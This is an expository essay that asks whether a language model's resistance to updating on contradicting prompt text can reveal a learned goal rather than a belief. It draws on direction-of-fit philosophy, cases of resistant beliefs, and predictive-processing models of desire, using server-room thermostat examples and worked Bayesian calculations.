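# Counterevidence tests in language models, and whether resistance to updating can reveal a goal

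## Beliefs, goals and the counterevidence test

A counterevidence test is an experiment in which researchers give a language model text that contradicts something it learned in training and record whether its answer changes. Most of these experiments are meant to show developers when a chatbot will follow an up-to-date document and when it will repeat an outdated fact. The results also bear on an older question in the philosophy of mind, because philosophers distinguish beliefs from desires partly by whether they should change in response to contrary evidence. A belief should, but a desire need not. If the same is true of a trained network's internal states, a claim that the model keeps making despite contrary evidence might reflect one of its goals and not just information it has stored. Researchers could then use these tests as an easy way to look for goals a network picked up in training.

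### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

Given a piece of text called a prompt, a language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) use the prompt "New Orleans is in", for which a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a very low one. To compute these probabilities, the model turns each token in the prompt into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then transforms each token's list. To produce longer text, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the end of the prompt and runs the model again.

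The model's weights are the adjustable numbers that determine these calculations. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token in a passage, and the training software then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. After training on a large part of the internet, the model can complete sentences about capitals, authors and company founders without help. A second phase, fine-tuning, adjusts the weights to favour answers that people rate highly. After that the weights normally stay fixed, and each new conversation starts from the same state. So a contradicting sentence in a prompt can change the model's answers in that conversation, but the model will go back to the stored fact in the next one.

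Parametric knowledge is the name for what a model can state from its weights alone. It would be convenient if researchers could point to the place where a given fact sits, but they mostly can't. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that her group could remove most of the neurons in which earlier work had located a model's knowledge, with little change in the model's predictions. The working definition therefore goes by output. *That's Deprecated!* (2025), a paper on code generation, splits a prompt into a context *c* and a query *q*, and defines the parametric knowledge of a model *M* as its response to the query alone:

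*y*<sub>PK</sub> = *M*(*q*)

A knowledge conflict arises when someone adds context that contradicts a model's original answer. The model may then repeat that answer, adopt the one in the context, or produce something else.

*Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025) gives the example of a model asked who currently runs Amazon Web Services. The model remembers the answer as Andy Jassy, but the prompt includes the statement that Matt Garman took over in June 2024. A model that answers "Garman" has followed the prompt, while one that answers "Jassy" has shown update resistance, meaning it kept its original answer (or most of its probability for that answer) after counterevidence.

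Resisting an update can be correct. In the Amazon case the prompt is the better source, but researchers also plant falsehoods. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) told 31 models things like "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. A model is right to answer Warsaw. They also checked what the models could answer without any planted statement. In that check, GPT-2 and the Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters named none of the book authors correctly. When such a model repeats a planted author's name, it hasn't changed its answer, because it had none.

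### Belief and goal as jobs

Words like "belief" and "goal" normally describe people, so it is fair to ask whether they apply to language models. One reply is to define both by what a state does. A belief-like representation is an internal state that carries information about how things are and that the system uses to produce its output. A goal-like representation is an internal state that steers the system's actions towards making the state's content true. Neither definition requires experience or understanding, so a system can have both kinds of state without having a mind.

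This follows the approach that philosophers call functionalism. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes it as the view that a state's role in a larger system determines whether it is a belief or a desire. Some functionalists would not attribute real beliefs or desires to machines, because they hold that the relevant roles include details of human psychology that an artificial system may lack. This report does not need to settle that dispute, since it uses "belief-like" and "goal-like" only to describe the role a state plays.

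Still, the role has to be more than a manner of speaking. As Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) point out in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, people say that a thermostat is "trying" to keep a room warm, whatever is going on inside it. The researchers therefore looked for internal states with three properties: the state forms before the action begins, can lead to different actions in different surroundings, and lasts while the action is under way. In a model writing short programs with several steps, they found such a state for the next step in the outputs of 122 attention heads (the separate units that carry out attention).

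Two details of that study matter for counterevidence. "Persistence" in it means that the state lasts through time. It does not mean that the state holds out against obstacles, and the models they studied did not robustly show that second kind of persistence. The other detail is that the model did not carry its goal forward from token to token. It kept re-reading the goal from the task description in the prompt, and when the researchers swapped what the relevant heads read there, the model switched to a different step about 94 percent of the time. So a goal-like state in a language model can be very easy to change through the prompt. (The swap amounts to a new instruction, though, and an instruction to do B is not evidence that A is false. A counterevidence test supplies the latter.)

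Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, studied belief using only models' outputs. They gave each model 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For every case they asked for 16 different outputs, including probabilities, yes-or-no decisions and bets. They then inferred a single number per case from some of the outputs, treated it as the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the remaining outputs. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. This approach seems to require no assumptions about minds, because it credits a model with a belief only if that belief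 helps predict the model's other outputs.

The method requires no assumptions about minds and no access to the network's internals. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that research on belief-like and desire-like states should stay grounded in behaviour, because methods that examine a network's internals are too fragile.

### What a belief-like representation has to do

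Herrmann and Levinstein, by contrast, look for a language model's beliefs inside the model. The usual ways of measuring a person's beliefs rely on bets and payments, and nobody can pay a language model. But researchers can read and alter every number inside one, which they can't do with a person. They usually use a probe, a small separate model that takes in some of these numbers and outputs whether the language model represents a sentence as true or false.

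For a representation to count as belief-like, Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions, each a matter of degree:

- **Accuracy.** The representation should be mostly right on settled questions where the model ought to know the answer.
- **Coherence.** It should respect logic and probability, and it should not change when someone rewords a sentence without changing its meaning.
- **Uniformity.** The same way of reading it should work across subjects, for cities as well as for numbers.
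- **Use.** The model should draw on it to produce its output. If researchers flip the representation of "umbrellas keep people dry" from true to false, the model's advice for a rainy day should get worse.

No single condition is enough. In earlier work, the two authors took probes that had scored over 80 percent on common facts and tested them on negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent. The probes had picked up something that coincided with truth on the original sentences but not on the negated ones.

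All four conditions concern a model at one moment, so they don't settle how a belief should change when new information comes in. For people, the standard answer is Bayesian. If *P*<sub>0</sub> gives your probabilities before you learn *E*, your new probability for any claim *A* should be *P*<sub>0</sub>(*A* | *E*), the old probability of *A* given *E*. Herrmann and Levinstein mention this rule but leave open whether belief in language models should require anything like it. A counterevidence test depends on an account of how beliefs should change, so its theoretical basis is weaker than that of the tests for accuracy or coherence.

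### The shopper, the detective and the server room

The classic illustration of how beliefs and goals differ comes from Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists might end up identical. Suppose, though, that the shopper's list says "butter" and he has put margarine in his basket. He has made a mistake in his shopping, and crossing out "butter" would not be a sensible way to correct it. If the detective has written "butter", the mistake is in his notes. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) summarises it, the detective repairs a mismatch by altering his list, and the shopper by altering the contents of the basket.

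Philosophers now call this difference direction of fit. When a belief and the world disagree, the belief should change. When a desire and the world disagree, the world should change, if the person can manage it. (Michael Smith later built a definition of belief and desire on the way each responds to contrary evidence.)

The same contrast applies to a machine. Suppose a system that cools a server room carries the content "the room is at 20 degrees", but the thermometer reads 30. If the content works as a belief, it should change to about 30, whereas if it works as a goal, it should stay at 20 and the system should cool the room until the thermometer reads 20. Some theories of action do write goals as statements of fact, and the wording doesn't matter much, since the shopper's list and the detective's list also had the same wording.

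A system with the goal still needs a belief about the current temperature. The fans come on because the target is 20 degrees and another part of the system registers 30. Evidence about the temperature changes that estimate but not the target.

The four conditions might not distinguish a belief from a goal either. Suppose an engineer checks the stored "20 degrees" against the thermometer during a month when the cooling works well. A target of 20 would match the readings almost perfectly, and the system would be using it. The two roles can be told apart only when the room's temperature differs from the stored value, which is why testing with counterevidence is appealing.

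A third possibility is that the content is a belief the system holds with great confidence. If the system gives its old estimate a hundred times the weight of the new reading, the weighted average is about 20.1 degrees, and the fans stay off. Someone who looks only at the stored number will find it at roughly 20 before and after, just as with the goal, and would have to look at the fans to tell the two apart.

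Most counterevidence tests on language models record only whether the answer changes, not whether the model tries to make its answer true. A question-answering model can produce only text unless someone connects it to other software. Keeping a claim against contrary evidence does not by itself show that the claim works as a goal. If a model keeps answering "Jassy" despite evidence that Andy Jassy has left the job in question, it would be strange to conclude that the model is trying to have him reinstated.

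## The argument that resistance marks a goal

Direction of fit began as a metaphor, and Michael Smith tried to turn it into a definition in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987). He was defending an idea that goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. To defend it, he needed a way to tell beliefs and desires apart.

Smith's proposal, which he repeated in *The Moral Problem* (1994), compares how beliefs and desires react to a perception. Suppose a person has a perception with the content that *p* is false, where *p* is a claim such as "the road is dry". A belief that *p* tends to disappear, while a desire that *p* tends to last and inclines her to make *p* true. Smith called this rough and simplified. In *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, Sobel and Copp (2001) consider it an admirable statement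 of the idea but argue against it.

The definition covers both whether a state survives contrary evidence and what it makes its holder do. Counterevidence tests usually capture only the first. To get from such a test to a goal, someone would have to argue roughly like this:

1. A belief gives way to evidence against it.
2. A goal does not.
3. For a language model, a passage in the prompt that contradicts a claim is evidence against that claim.
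4. So if a model's representation of a claim does not give way to such a passage, the representation is goal-like.

The three premises have problems, but even if they were true without exception, the conclusion would not follow. Premises 1 and 3 show only that the representation that resists updating is not a belief. Premise 2 doesn't show that it is a goal, because "all goals persist" does not imply that whatever persists is a goal. The argument also needs the assumption that every representation is either a belief or a goal, and people have plenty of mental states that are neither, such as suppositions and daydreams.

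### Beliefs that stay put

Sobel and Copp test the first premise with three invented people. Fred sees enormous black clouds coming and agrees that it looks like rain, but he stays sure that it will not rain. Nicole is sure that God exists, although she admits that the evil in the world makes it appear otherwise. Jim is sure that 2 + 2 = 4 and would stay sure no matter how things appeared. Anyone who keeps the first premise has to say that Fred merely wishes for a dry day and that Jim merely wishes that 2 + 2 made 4.

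Law (2007), in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, adds the more familiar case of someone standing at a great height, who can keep believing that she is about to fall even while she plainly sees that the floor is solid.

Jim is the most useful of these people for thinking about language models, because a model's confident factual memories also resist contradiction. A model that answers "Warsaw" whatever the prompt claims about Poland's capital is more like Jim than like someone who resists because of a goal.

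A defender of the premise might set Jim aside because no evidence against 2 + 2 = 4 could exist. Helton (2020) treats such cases this way in *If You Can’t Change What You Believe, You Don’t Believe It*. If nothing could count against a view, its holder never fails to respond to counterevidence, so the view can still be a belief. That reasoning works for arithmetic, but it doesn't apply to Fred, whose black clouds are good evidence, or to most of what a model learns in training, since a capital city can move and a chief executive can resign.

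### Goals that give way

Sobel and Copp challenge the second premise with the example of Sue, who says she roots for the 49ers, an American football team, but changes teams whenever her current one starts losing. While she supports the 49ers, she wants them to win, but seeing them lose removes that desire, which is what Smith's definition predicts for a belief. One could object that Sue might really want to be on the winning side. Sobel and Copp answer that she can get that only by actually wanting a particular team to win, and that this more specific desire is the one that disappears.

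Real people do something similar with more at stake. Law cites the economist Amartya Sen's finding that Indian women typically rated their health as better than men rated theirs, although the women were no healthier. In Sen's explanation, the women knew they had less access to health care and had stopped wanting what they didn't expect to get.

Instrumental goals, which someone holds only as a means to something else, are dropped for a more ordinary reason, which is that the means turns out not to work. For example, the system that cools the server room might have the goal of running a spare fan because the fan helps to keep the room at 20 degrees. If the fan turns out to blow in hot air, a sensible system drops that goal. Smith himself is the most prominent defender of a view that Cox (2020) describes in *Constitutivism about Instrumental Desire and Introspective Belief*. On this view, an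 instrumental desire partly consists of the belief that the means will work, so losing the belief would mean losing the desire.

The fan example does not strictly refute Smith's definition. The goal's content is "the spare fan is running", and the evidence that removes the goal does not contradict this. A reading that the fan has stopped would contradict it, and the system would switch the fan back on. A defender could therefore narrow the second premise to say that a goal that *p* persists despite evidence that *p* is false, but may not persist given evidence that *p* is useless. This version best fits final goals, which are held for their own sake. Sinhababu defends the Humean claim that reasoning can change a desire only if another desire is among its premises, and evidence about the world contains no desires. Sue and the women in Sen's example are still counterexamples, though.

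For someone searching a network, these cases mean that a goal might yield and go unnoticed.

### When a passage counts as evidence

The third premise inherits the most serious difficulty in Smith's definition, which refers to "a perception with the content that not p". The simpler phrase "a perception that not p" would have made the definition circular, because nobody would say a woman perceives that the road is wet unless she believed it was. But she could have a perception with the *content* that the road is wet and take it for an illusion. Experienced drivers do this on hot days, when puddles seem to lie on the road ahead. Their belief that the road is dry shows no tendency to disappear despite this perception.

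Sobel and Copp present this as a dilemma. If the contrary state is a belief, the definition is circular. If it is only an appearance, the person can dismiss it, and her belief will survive just as a desire would. Requiring an appearance that she accepts as evidence would not remove the circularity, because accepting something as evidence against *p* already involves believing something about it.

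They also consider allowing a contrary state of any kind. Beliefs would then no longer be the only states that give way. A new desire not to visit Paris can end an intention to go there, and settled contentment with never having seen Paris can end the desire to see it.

The same dilemma arises with a passage in a prompt. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller planted falsehoods such as "The capital of Poland is London". That sentence certainly reaches the model, but so far it is only like the puddle on the hot road. In pre-training, a model has to predict how all kinds of internet text continue, including novels, jokes, quotations and honest mistakes. If the model still answers "Warsaw", perhaps nothing inside it treats the planted sentence as information about Poland. Such a trial can't show whether the stored content is a belief or a goal.

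Researchers could count only the trials in which the model accepts the passage as evidence. They would then have to establish that the model represents the passage as reliable, and that representation is itself belief-like. They would therefore need a way to recognise beliefs before they could use the test, which was supposed to provide one.

This circularity is a bigger problem for the definition than for the test. Smith wanted to explain what a belief is, and a circular definition can't do that. An experimenter can take a notion of belief from elsewhere, such as Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions. She can also check whether passages in the same style, from the same apparent source, change the model's answers to other questions. If they do, and the model resists updating on only one claim, distrust of the source is a poor explanation for the resistance. She can therefore check the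 third premise in each experiment.

A changed answer is ambiguous too. Helton points out that people can reason from a supposition as freely as from a belief. A geometry student trying to prove that no triangle has four sides may start by supposing that one does. A model that answers "London" could similarly be working from the prompt without giving up the stored fact. So a changed answer doesn't prove that the stored content was a belief that the model gave up.

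### Hidden tendencies

Smith wrote only that beliefs *tend* to disappear, and a tendency can be present without showing. Law gives the example of sugar, which is soluble even though it won't dissolve in water already saturated with sugar. On this reading, Fred's belief has the right tendency, but something is interfering with it, a factor philosophers call a mask.

Law does not think this saves Smith's argument. He imagines drawing two lines of equal length with a metre-stick, then adding the marks at their ends that produce the Müller-Lyer illusion. The lines now look unequal, but he still believes they are equal, and he sees no reason to think that belief has any tendency to vanish. This seems a little hasty, because his belief rests on a measurement that he trusts more than the look of the lines, and a second measurement with a different result would presumably change his mind. The illusion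 does show that a belief responds to all of a person's evidence, so a single contrary appearance is a weak test of it.

Clinical delusions are a harder case, because patients keep them despite what looks like overwhelming evidence. Flores (2021) argues in *Delusional Evidence-Responsiveness* that these patients can still respond to evidence. Someone who can run ten kilometres in under 40 minutes does so only when she is rested, uninjured and trying hard. Similarly, a person may be able to respond to evidence even if strange experiences, strong motives or biases nearly always interfere.

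Flores discusses a patient known as LU, who believed that she was dead. When an examiner asked how she had known that her grandmother was dead, LU replied that her grandmother's eyes were closed and she did not move. LU admitted that her own moving and talking didn't fit with being dead, and she became less certain. Within a week the delusion appeared to be gone. Other patients go out of their way to avoid contrary evidence, which would be odd if the evidence could not affect them.

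Flores's more general paper, *Why Think that Belief is Evidence-Responsive?*, makes the capacity to update on evidence a requirement for belief. If someone could receive evidence in good conditions, with no masks (factors that keep the capacity from showing), and still not update, the attitude is not a belief. Applied to language models, this means that one failure to update counts for little and that researchers should vary the conditions. One clear revision would show that the capacity exists, as long as the model wasn't merely playing along. It is hard to say what would count as a mask in a language model. A very long prompt that buries the evidence might, as might fine-tuning that rewarded the model for standing by its answers. But one could then blame any failure to update on a mask that nobody has found yet.

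### If it isn't a belief, what is it?

Helton also requires that believers be *able* to revise their beliefs, whether or not they are inclined to. She argues that a person with strong, undefeated evidence against a belief ought, other things being equal, to revise it, and that people can have this obligation only if they can meet it with the psychological mechanisms and skills they already have.

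Helton's test case is Sheryl, who learns on good evidence that the local farmers' market takes place on Fridays. A small brain lesion then makes her unable to give up this view. When the market moves to Sundays, Sheryl sees the flyers, hears about the move from her friends, and even wanders into the market on a Sunday by accident, yet she keeps turning up on Fridays. Helton concludes that Sheryl no longer *believes* the market is on Fridays. Helton admits that this is hard to accept, and many people would rather give up one of her premises. But even she classes the state as a supposition, a pretence or a thought that Sheryl merely entertains, not as a desire for the market to be on Fridays.

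(The phrase "already have" matters for a language model. If only further training could change an answer, that would look more like giving the model a new mechanism than like persuading it, so on Helton's view the stored content would probably not be a belief.)

*Religious Credence is not Factual Belief* (Van Leeuwen, 2014) proposes that religious credence is another kind of state that resists evidence. On his account, factual beliefs guide action in every setting, supply the background for other attitudes, and tend to disappear when contrary evidence arrives. Religious credences generally do none of this and are closer to imagining. He cites a study of people leaving cults in which a conflict of values, such as discovering that the guru had behaved immorally, set off the last stage of doubt in 71 percent of cases.

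Levy, in *Religious beliefs are factual beliefs*, rejects the division. He surveys evidence that beliefs about ordinary matters can also guide behaviour in some settings and not others, while religious beliefs often guide behaviour well outside religious contexts. A review of Van Leeuwen's later book, *Religion as Make-Believe*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes believers whose only map of the world includes God's creation and who reject whatever conflicts with it. If that description is accurate, a factual belief can be as resistant to counterevidence as anything on Van Leeuwen's list.

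The argument about language models doesn't depend on how this dispute is resolved. The participants disagree over whether resistant states are beliefs, suppositions, pretences or credences, and hardly anyone classes them as desires. The closest view in Flores's survey of the literature is Andy Egan's suggestion that a delusion might be a hybrid, part belief and part desire or imagination. So even if someone proved that a resistant representation is not a belief, "goal" would be only one candidate among several, and not clearly the best.

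### What ought to happen

Another way to save direction of fit is to define it by what states *ought* to do. Anscombe seems to have meant it this way, since she asked where the mistake lies. Fred's belief ought to give way even if it doesn't. Sobel and Copp discuss Nick Zangwill's 1998 version, in which a state counts as a belief that *p* only if a perceptual experience that *p* would make the state rational. It counts as a desire that *p* only if the state alone would make it rational to intend to bring *p* about.

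They raise two objections. First, the perceptual experience has to function as a belief without being one, so the earlier dilemma still applies. Second, the order of explanation seems backwards. A state ought to follow the evidence because it is a belief, so that norm can't also be what makes it a belief.

Law thinks the norm needs qualifying, since people ought to keep believing that the lines are equal even though they look unequal. With that correction, it becomes the familiar advice to proportion beliefs to the evidence. He also thinks a single state could fall under both kinds of norm. If someone offered you a vast sum to believe that pixies are marching along the nearest wall, and you somehow managed it, the evidence would give you a reason to drop the belief and the money would give you a reason to keep it.

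The normative reading can't help an experimenter find goals in a network, whatever its merits as philosophy. An experiment records only what a representation does, and a representation that resists evidence could be a goal or a belief that fails to update as it should. To know whether it ought to update, the experimenter would already have to know which of the two it is.

### What resistance is still worth

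If each premise holds only as a tendency, resistance might still be fallible evidence of a goal. How much it is worth depends on how often goals resist compared with beliefs. Leaving other kinds of state aside, Bayes' rule gives:

*P*(goal | resists) / *P*(belief | resists) = (*P*(resists | goal) / *P*(resists | belief)) × (*P*(goal) / *P*(belief))

How strongly resistance indicates a goal depends heavily on how often ordinary beliefs also resist. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one representation in a hundred is a goal and the rest are beliefs, and that 90 percent of goals and 30 percent of beliefs resist a contradicting passage. A representation that resists would then have about a 3 percent chance of being a goal. If only 1 percent of beliefs resisted, the chance would be about 48 percent. If beliefs resisted as often as goals, the chance would stay at 1 percent, and the test would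 provide no evidence either way.

The formula also doesn't specify what has to resist updating. Law remarks that you can want cake while seeing that you have none. Someone in this position will answer "no" if asked whether she has any cake, so her answer follows the evidence even though her desire persists. Similarly, a model with a goal that *p* and a sound estimate of the facts should concede that *p* is false, and a model that insists on *p* looks more like Fred. Resistance in a model's answers may therefore even count slightly against its having a goal, unless the system keeps its goals in the same form as its factual estimates.

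The neglected second half of Smith's definition, which identifies a goal by action that would help to make *p* true, fits the cases better. Jim does nothing to make 2 + 2 equal 4. Sheryl goes to the usual spot with her bags, whereas someone who wanted a Friday market would complain to the organisers. She acts *as if p*, but that is not enough to show a goal. Helton notes that a person pretending to be an elephant may wave an arm like a trunk, and this doesn't bring him any closer to being an elephant.

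Someone can have a goal without acting on it. Sue wants her team to win but can't do much about the score. Smith suggested that someone who desires *p* might show it by being willing to buy lottery tickets with *p* as the prize, but Sobel and Copp reply that Sue wants her team to win a real contest, which no lottery can award. They doubt that direction of fit alone can define belief or desire, and they expect any workable account to draw on many of a state's roles, including the inferences it supports.

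Even so, the second half suggests a better use for counterevidence. If Fred dismisses the black clouds, he will leave his umbrella at home because he sees nothing to deal with. Someone who wants to keep the garden party dry will take the same clouds seriously and put up a tent. An experimenter could therefore give a system convincing evidence that *p* is false and a means of changing the situation, then watch whether it starts working to make *p* true.

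## Goals written as predictions

Some neuroscientists and philosophers think a goal is a kind of belief that doesn't update. Their view belongs to predictive processing, a family of theories in which the brain constantly predicts the signals it is about to receive from the senses. Prediction error is the difference between the predicted signal and the actual one, and according to the most ambitious of these theories, everything the brain does serves to reduce it.

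In *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, Yon, Heyes and Press describe two ways the brain can make its predictions match the world. It can revise a prediction, which is how it perceives things, or it can move the body so that the prediction comes true. Researchers call the second active inference. To pick up a mug, the brain predicts (falsely) that the hand is already holding it, and reflexes then move the hand until it is. On the same account, a hungry rat presses a lever because it expects not to be hungry.

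If the theory is right, a goal is a prediction that the system protects from evidence, so the premise that goals survive contrary evidence follows almost directly. A counterevidence test would then be looking for a property that goals have, but other predictions can have it too.

### Precision, and the same answer from two systems

How far a prediction moves depends on precision, the weight the system gives to a prediction or a reading. In *Predictions, precision, and agentive attention*, the philosopher Andy Clark equates precision with inverse variance. A thermometer whose readings scatter widely around the true temperature has high variance and therefore low precision.

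Suppose the system that cools the server room starts with a prediction *m* of precision *w*<sub>m</sub> and receives a reading *x* of precision *w*<sub>x</sub>. If both kinds of uncertainty follow a bell curve, the correct Bayesian estimate is the precision-weighted mean:

estimate = (*w*<sub>m</sub> × *m* + *w*<sub>x</sub> × *x*) / (*w*<sub>m</sub> + *w*<sub>x</sub>)

If the prediction is 20 degrees with precision 99 and the reading is 30 degrees with precision 1, the estimate weighted by precision is (99 × 20 + 1 × 30) / 100 = 20.1 degrees. Swapping the precisions changes the estimate to (1 × 20 + 99 × 30) / 100 = 29.9 degrees.

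In the first case, the estimate and the thermometer still differ by 9.9 degrees. If the system sends this error to the fans, they cool the room until the thermometer reads the predicted 20 degrees, so the prediction works as a goal.

A device that only logs the temperature can use the same weights because its thermometer is unreliable. It also arrives at 20.1, but it treats the remaining 9.9 degrees as thermometer noise. As with the firm belief described earlier, the update alone doesn't show whether a goal produced it.

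Yon and colleagues list reasons for a system to give its predictions high precision: the incoming evidence is noisy or ambiguous, the system is very confident about what to expect, or the world seems stable. None of these reasons involves wanting the prediction to be true.

Repeating the evidence helps a little to distinguish a belief from a goal. If the log-keeping device treats each reading as independent, its estimate after *n* readings of 30 should be (99 × 20 + *n* × 30) / (99 + *n*), which reaches 25 degrees after 99 readings and about 29 after 990. A prediction that serves as a goal must not drift like this, because the system would then stop cooling the room after a long enough heatwave. But a belief with a precision of 9,900 would still be at about 20.1 after 99 readings. And if the device assigns a substantial probability to the thermometer being stuck at 30, it should not treat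 the readings as independent, and its estimate should hardly move.

### Optimistic priors

Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, argue that "predictive processing" covers two different theories of what moves an agent to act. In the first, which they call optimistic, the agent has only predictions. Some of these are optimistic priors, which are predictions that a favourable state holds, kept so firmly that the system acts to fulfil them rather than revising them. Examples are the predictions of a full stomach and a body temperature of around 37 degrees.

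Optimistic priors are meant to solve the dark room problem. An agent that only wanted to avoid prediction errors could sit in a dark room, predict darkness and never be wrong, but real animals don't do this. If the agent keeps predicting a full stomach even as it gets hungrier, it can remove the resulting error only by leaving the room to eat.

For a goal written as a prediction to work, the agent has to be wrong about its surroundings. Many places are cold or have no food, and an agent that learned this and adjusted its expectations would stop looking for warmth or food. Junker and colleagues mention a 2009 simulation in which researchers avoided this problem by first showing an agent the correct sequence of actions without letting it intervene. When the agent was later allowed to act, it made its observations match the sequence it had learned.

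In *Beyond desire* (2019), Clark argues that desires consist entirely of such predictions. On his account, desires are webs of prior "beliefs", some of which bring about action, and a single construct can serve as both belief and desire.

Yon and colleagues object that a prediction can't work as a belief and a desire at once. Precision is zero-sum, so giving more weight to a prediction means giving less to the evidence that could change it. A prediction with enough weight to work as a desire is therefore no longer a belief that responds to evidence. In the server room, the system that cools because it firmly predicts 20 degrees estimates the temperature at 20.1. It treats the thermometer reading only as an error to remove, and it has no state that represents the room as being at 30.

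People monitor their movements and correct a reach if something disturbs it halfway. This is hard to explain if one state has to serve as both the target and the estimate, because a person reaching for a mug would then have to suspend her perception of her own hand until the movement was complete. Yon and colleagues also point to drug users who expect no pleasure from a drug but feel a strong compulsion to take it, and to people with obsessive-compulsive disorder who feel driven to perform actions that they believe will achieve nothing. These cases, too, are hard to describe with only one kind of state.

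A defender could reply that the prediction that resists updating and the estimate that follows the evidence are at different levels of the brain. Yon and colleagues accept that some levels may not distinguish belief from desire, and they object only to the claim that no level does. But the theory then needs one state to represent where the hand should be and another to represent where it is, and its main attraction was that it was supposed to make this distinction unnecessary.

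### The contaminated water

The philosopher Colin Klein argued in *What do predictive coders want?* that the proposed solutions to the dark room problem either fit the evidence badly or require too much computation. His later chapter, *A Humean challenge to predictive coding* (2021), builds on the philosopher David Lewis's view that any set of values can go with any set of beliefs.

Junker and colleagues explain that chapter's argument with an example. Suppose a person drinks water because she predicts "when I am thirsty, I drink water". This prediction has to be practically unrevisable to make her act, since otherwise she could remove the error by revising the prediction and stay thirsty. But if she learns that the water is contaminated, she ought to revise the prediction, so it also has to be revisable.

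One could add a rule that lets her revise it only in such cases. The rule can't be ordinary Bayesian updating, because a long spell of thirst without a drink would then count as evidence that she doesn't drink when thirsty. The prediction would have to include the exception, as in "unless the water is contaminated, when I am thirsty, I drink water". But water can also be too hot, belong to someone else, or be needed to put out a fire. Even a fairly simple animal would need a very long list of exceptions, most of them for situations it had never encountered.

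If desires are separate from beliefs, the case is easy to explain. The person keeps all her beliefs about thirst and water, adds the belief that this water is contaminated, and comes to prefer a bottled drink.

Clark answered the general worry about motivation before Klein's chapter appeared. As Junker and colleagues explain it, he treats a desire as a counterfactual prediction of what the agent would observe if she acted in a certain way. The precision of these predictions determines how strongly each one moves her. One reply to Klein, then, is that the contamination could lower the precision of the prediction that she drinks tap water, without refuting it, until another prediction, about a bottle, takes over.

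This replaces the list of exceptions with the question of what sets the precision. Junker and colleagues argue that if the agent sets it as she sees fit, her desires are part of the explanation again, only unacknowledged. The same question arises in Clark's account of attention. When two films are projected on top of each other, a viewer can choose to follow one of them. Clark argues that she does this by predicting that she is already seeing that film, which raises the precision of its signals. But if the signals from the two films were initially equally precise, it is unclear why she predicted seeing that film rather than the other.

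One answer, from *Desire and motivation in predictive processing*, is that affect (roughly, feeling) helps to set precision. That may well be true of people. But in Klein's example, the disgust that makes contaminated water less attractive looks a lot like an evaluation of the water, so it is doubtful that the account does without values.

Junker and colleagues report another reply, from Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (not the Smith who defined direction of fit), who argued in 2022 that predictive processing never had to abolish desires. Its more recent mathematics contains terms that function exactly as desires do in everyday psychology, including having the right direction of fit. This reply gives Klein most of what he asked for, but it applies only to the second of the two theories, which has a different structure from the first.

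### Preferences that score plans

In the second theory, the agent has a separate distribution over preferred outcomes, called a preference prior. It uses this distribution to score plans, not to estimate the current state. Junker and colleagues trace the idea to a 2015 paper by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others.

The standard version stores three sets of numbers. Matrix *A* contains the probability of each observation in each state of the world, and matrix *B* contains the probability that an action turns one state into another. Both change with experience. A third matrix, *C*, contains the preferences, and evidence about the world does not change it.

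The agent gives each plan a score called its expected free energy, and lower scores are better. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, write it, for a single future moment, as the sum of two terms:

*G*(*π*) = *D*<sub>KL</sub>[*Q*(*o* | *π*) ‖ *P*(*o* | *C*)] + E<sub>*Q*(*s* | *π*)</sub>[H[*P*(*o* | *s*)]]

- *π* is a plan, meaning a sequence of actions, and *G*(*π*) is its expected free energy.
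- *o* is a possible observation, such as a thermometer reading, and *s* is a possible state of the world, such as the room's actual temperature.
- *Q*(*o* | *π*) is the probability that the agent gives to each observation if it follows the plan, and *Q*(*s* | *π*) is the same for states.
- *P*(*o* | *C*) is the preference prior, which gives wanted observations a high probability.
- *D*<sub>KL</sub>[*Q* ‖ *P*] is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. To compute it, one multiplies *Q*(*o*) by ln(*Q*(*o*)/*P*(*o*)) for each observation and adds up the results. It is zero when the two distributions match.
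- H[*P*(*o* | *s*)] is the entropy of the observations in a given state, or how unpredictable they are there. E stands for the average over the states that the plan might lead to.

The first term, often called risk, is large if the plan would probably lead to unwanted observations. The second, called ambiguity, is large if the plan leads to places where observations reveal little about the state of the world. A dark room is such a place, so the agent has a reason to leave it even before it gets hungry.

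The agent then turns the scores into probabilities:

*P*(*π*) = exp(−*G*(*π*)/*β*) / Σ exp(−*G*(*π*′)/*β*)

The sum runs over all available plans *π*′. The number *β* is a mathematical "temperature", and the lower it is, the more consistently the agent picks the best plan.

Suppose the thermometer in the server room is reliable, so the system gives a reading of 30 degrees nearly all the weight and concludes that the room is at about 30. Its preference prior assigns a probability of 0.9 to a reading of 20 and 0.1 to a reading of 30. The system is sure that the reading would fall to 20 with the fans on and stay at 30 with them off. Ambiguity is then zero for both plans. Running the fans scores ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11, and leaving them off scores ln(1/0.1), or about 2.30. The system runs the fans with a probability of 90 percent when *β* = 1 and about 99 percent when *β* = 0.5. Its preference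 for 20 leads it to cool the room, while its estimate of the temperature can still follow the thermometer.

Junker and colleagues make the same point with an agent that prefers to see red and explores a world where everything is blue. The agent learns that its world is blue but still prefers red.

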